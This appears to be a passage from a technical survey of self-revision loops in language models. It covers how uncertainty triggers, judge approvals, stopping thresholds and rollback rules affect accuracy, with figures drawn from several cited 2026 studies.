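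The trigger can also work without a judge. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) measured how widely DeepSeek-v3.2 spread its probability over the ten options of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. If the spread was wide or the top option had a probability below 0.6, Sun gave the model its previous answer and had it solve the question again. Retrying these questions, 61% of the 12,032 tested, raised overall accuracy from 60.7% to 84.0%. Retrying every question gave 84.4%, so the confident answers contained few errors that a second attempt would have fixed.

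Sun's trigger sent 7,347 questions back for a second attempt, although only 4,726 first answers were wrong, so at least 2,621 of the answers it sent back were correct. This did little harm because the second attempt was much better than the first. With a reviser like the one in the stress setting, the same trigger would do serious harm.

Zhang found that a learned trigger can also start revision too rarely. On Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. A classifier that decided from the first answer whether to revise left accuracy at 56.1%. Choosing the policy that looked best for each model and task, with no revision as an option, still gave lower accuracy than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

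In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026), models saw their previous answer with a numerical uncertainty score and decided whether to revise it. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by as much as 23.6 points when the models were asked to reason first. The paper suggests turning such scores into an explicit rule for keeping, revising or withholding an answer.

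### Errors accepted at the first check

Rollback needs at least two drafts to choose from. In *ACE*, the 35 tasks that passed the first check had only one version each, so no later rule could have replaced any that were wrong. Jang and colleagues could replay their logs with a passing score lower than 4, but not higher, because the logs don't contain the extra revisions that a higher passing score would have triggered.

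The stopping rule from Wu and colleagues somewhat affects the first check, since a higher threshold for b requires more acceptances. In the favourable setting, the loop stops only with seven or eight acceptances. If the verdicts were independent, about 1.5% of wrong first drafts would pass, compared with 24% under a simple majority. The real reduction is probably much smaller because judges often repeat their mistakes. Any wrong draft that meets the threshold becomes the final answer.

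Giving a model another chance after it has approved its answer may not help either. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, checked its answer and then answered again. It approved about a third of its wrong answers and then changed only 0.2% of those, compared with 72.7% of the wrong answers it had rejected.

The loop can fix those errors only if something can override the judge's approval. One option is to require a minimum number of drafts. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that *Self-Refine* stopped after a single check on most questions, and describes a variant in which the judge cannot accept an answer until the model has produced at least two revisions. Like forced revision, this lets the reviser change every correct first draft, so it suits a careful reviser or a loop that keeps the original as a candidate.

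An uncertainty trigger sends fewer correct drafts back for revision. Suppose a judge has accepted 76 correct drafts and 12 wrong ones, and the trigger sends back half of the wrong drafts and a tenth of the correct ones. If revision fixes 50% of the wrong drafts it receives (R) and breaks 25% of the correct ones (D), the loop fixes three more errors and breaks about two correct answers. Stopping and rollback rules could not have fixed any of the 12 wrong drafts. A keep-best rule could prevent some of the breakages, but it would have to compare drafts using something other than the verdict of the judge that accepted the wrong ones.

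The uncertainty trigger helps only if it responds to errors that the judge misses. When one model both writes and judges, its confidence may influence both the trigger and the verdict. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* found that confidence drives the model's verdict on its own answer, more strongly for factual questions than for judgments about sentences. A confident error is then likely to pass the judge without setting off the trigger.
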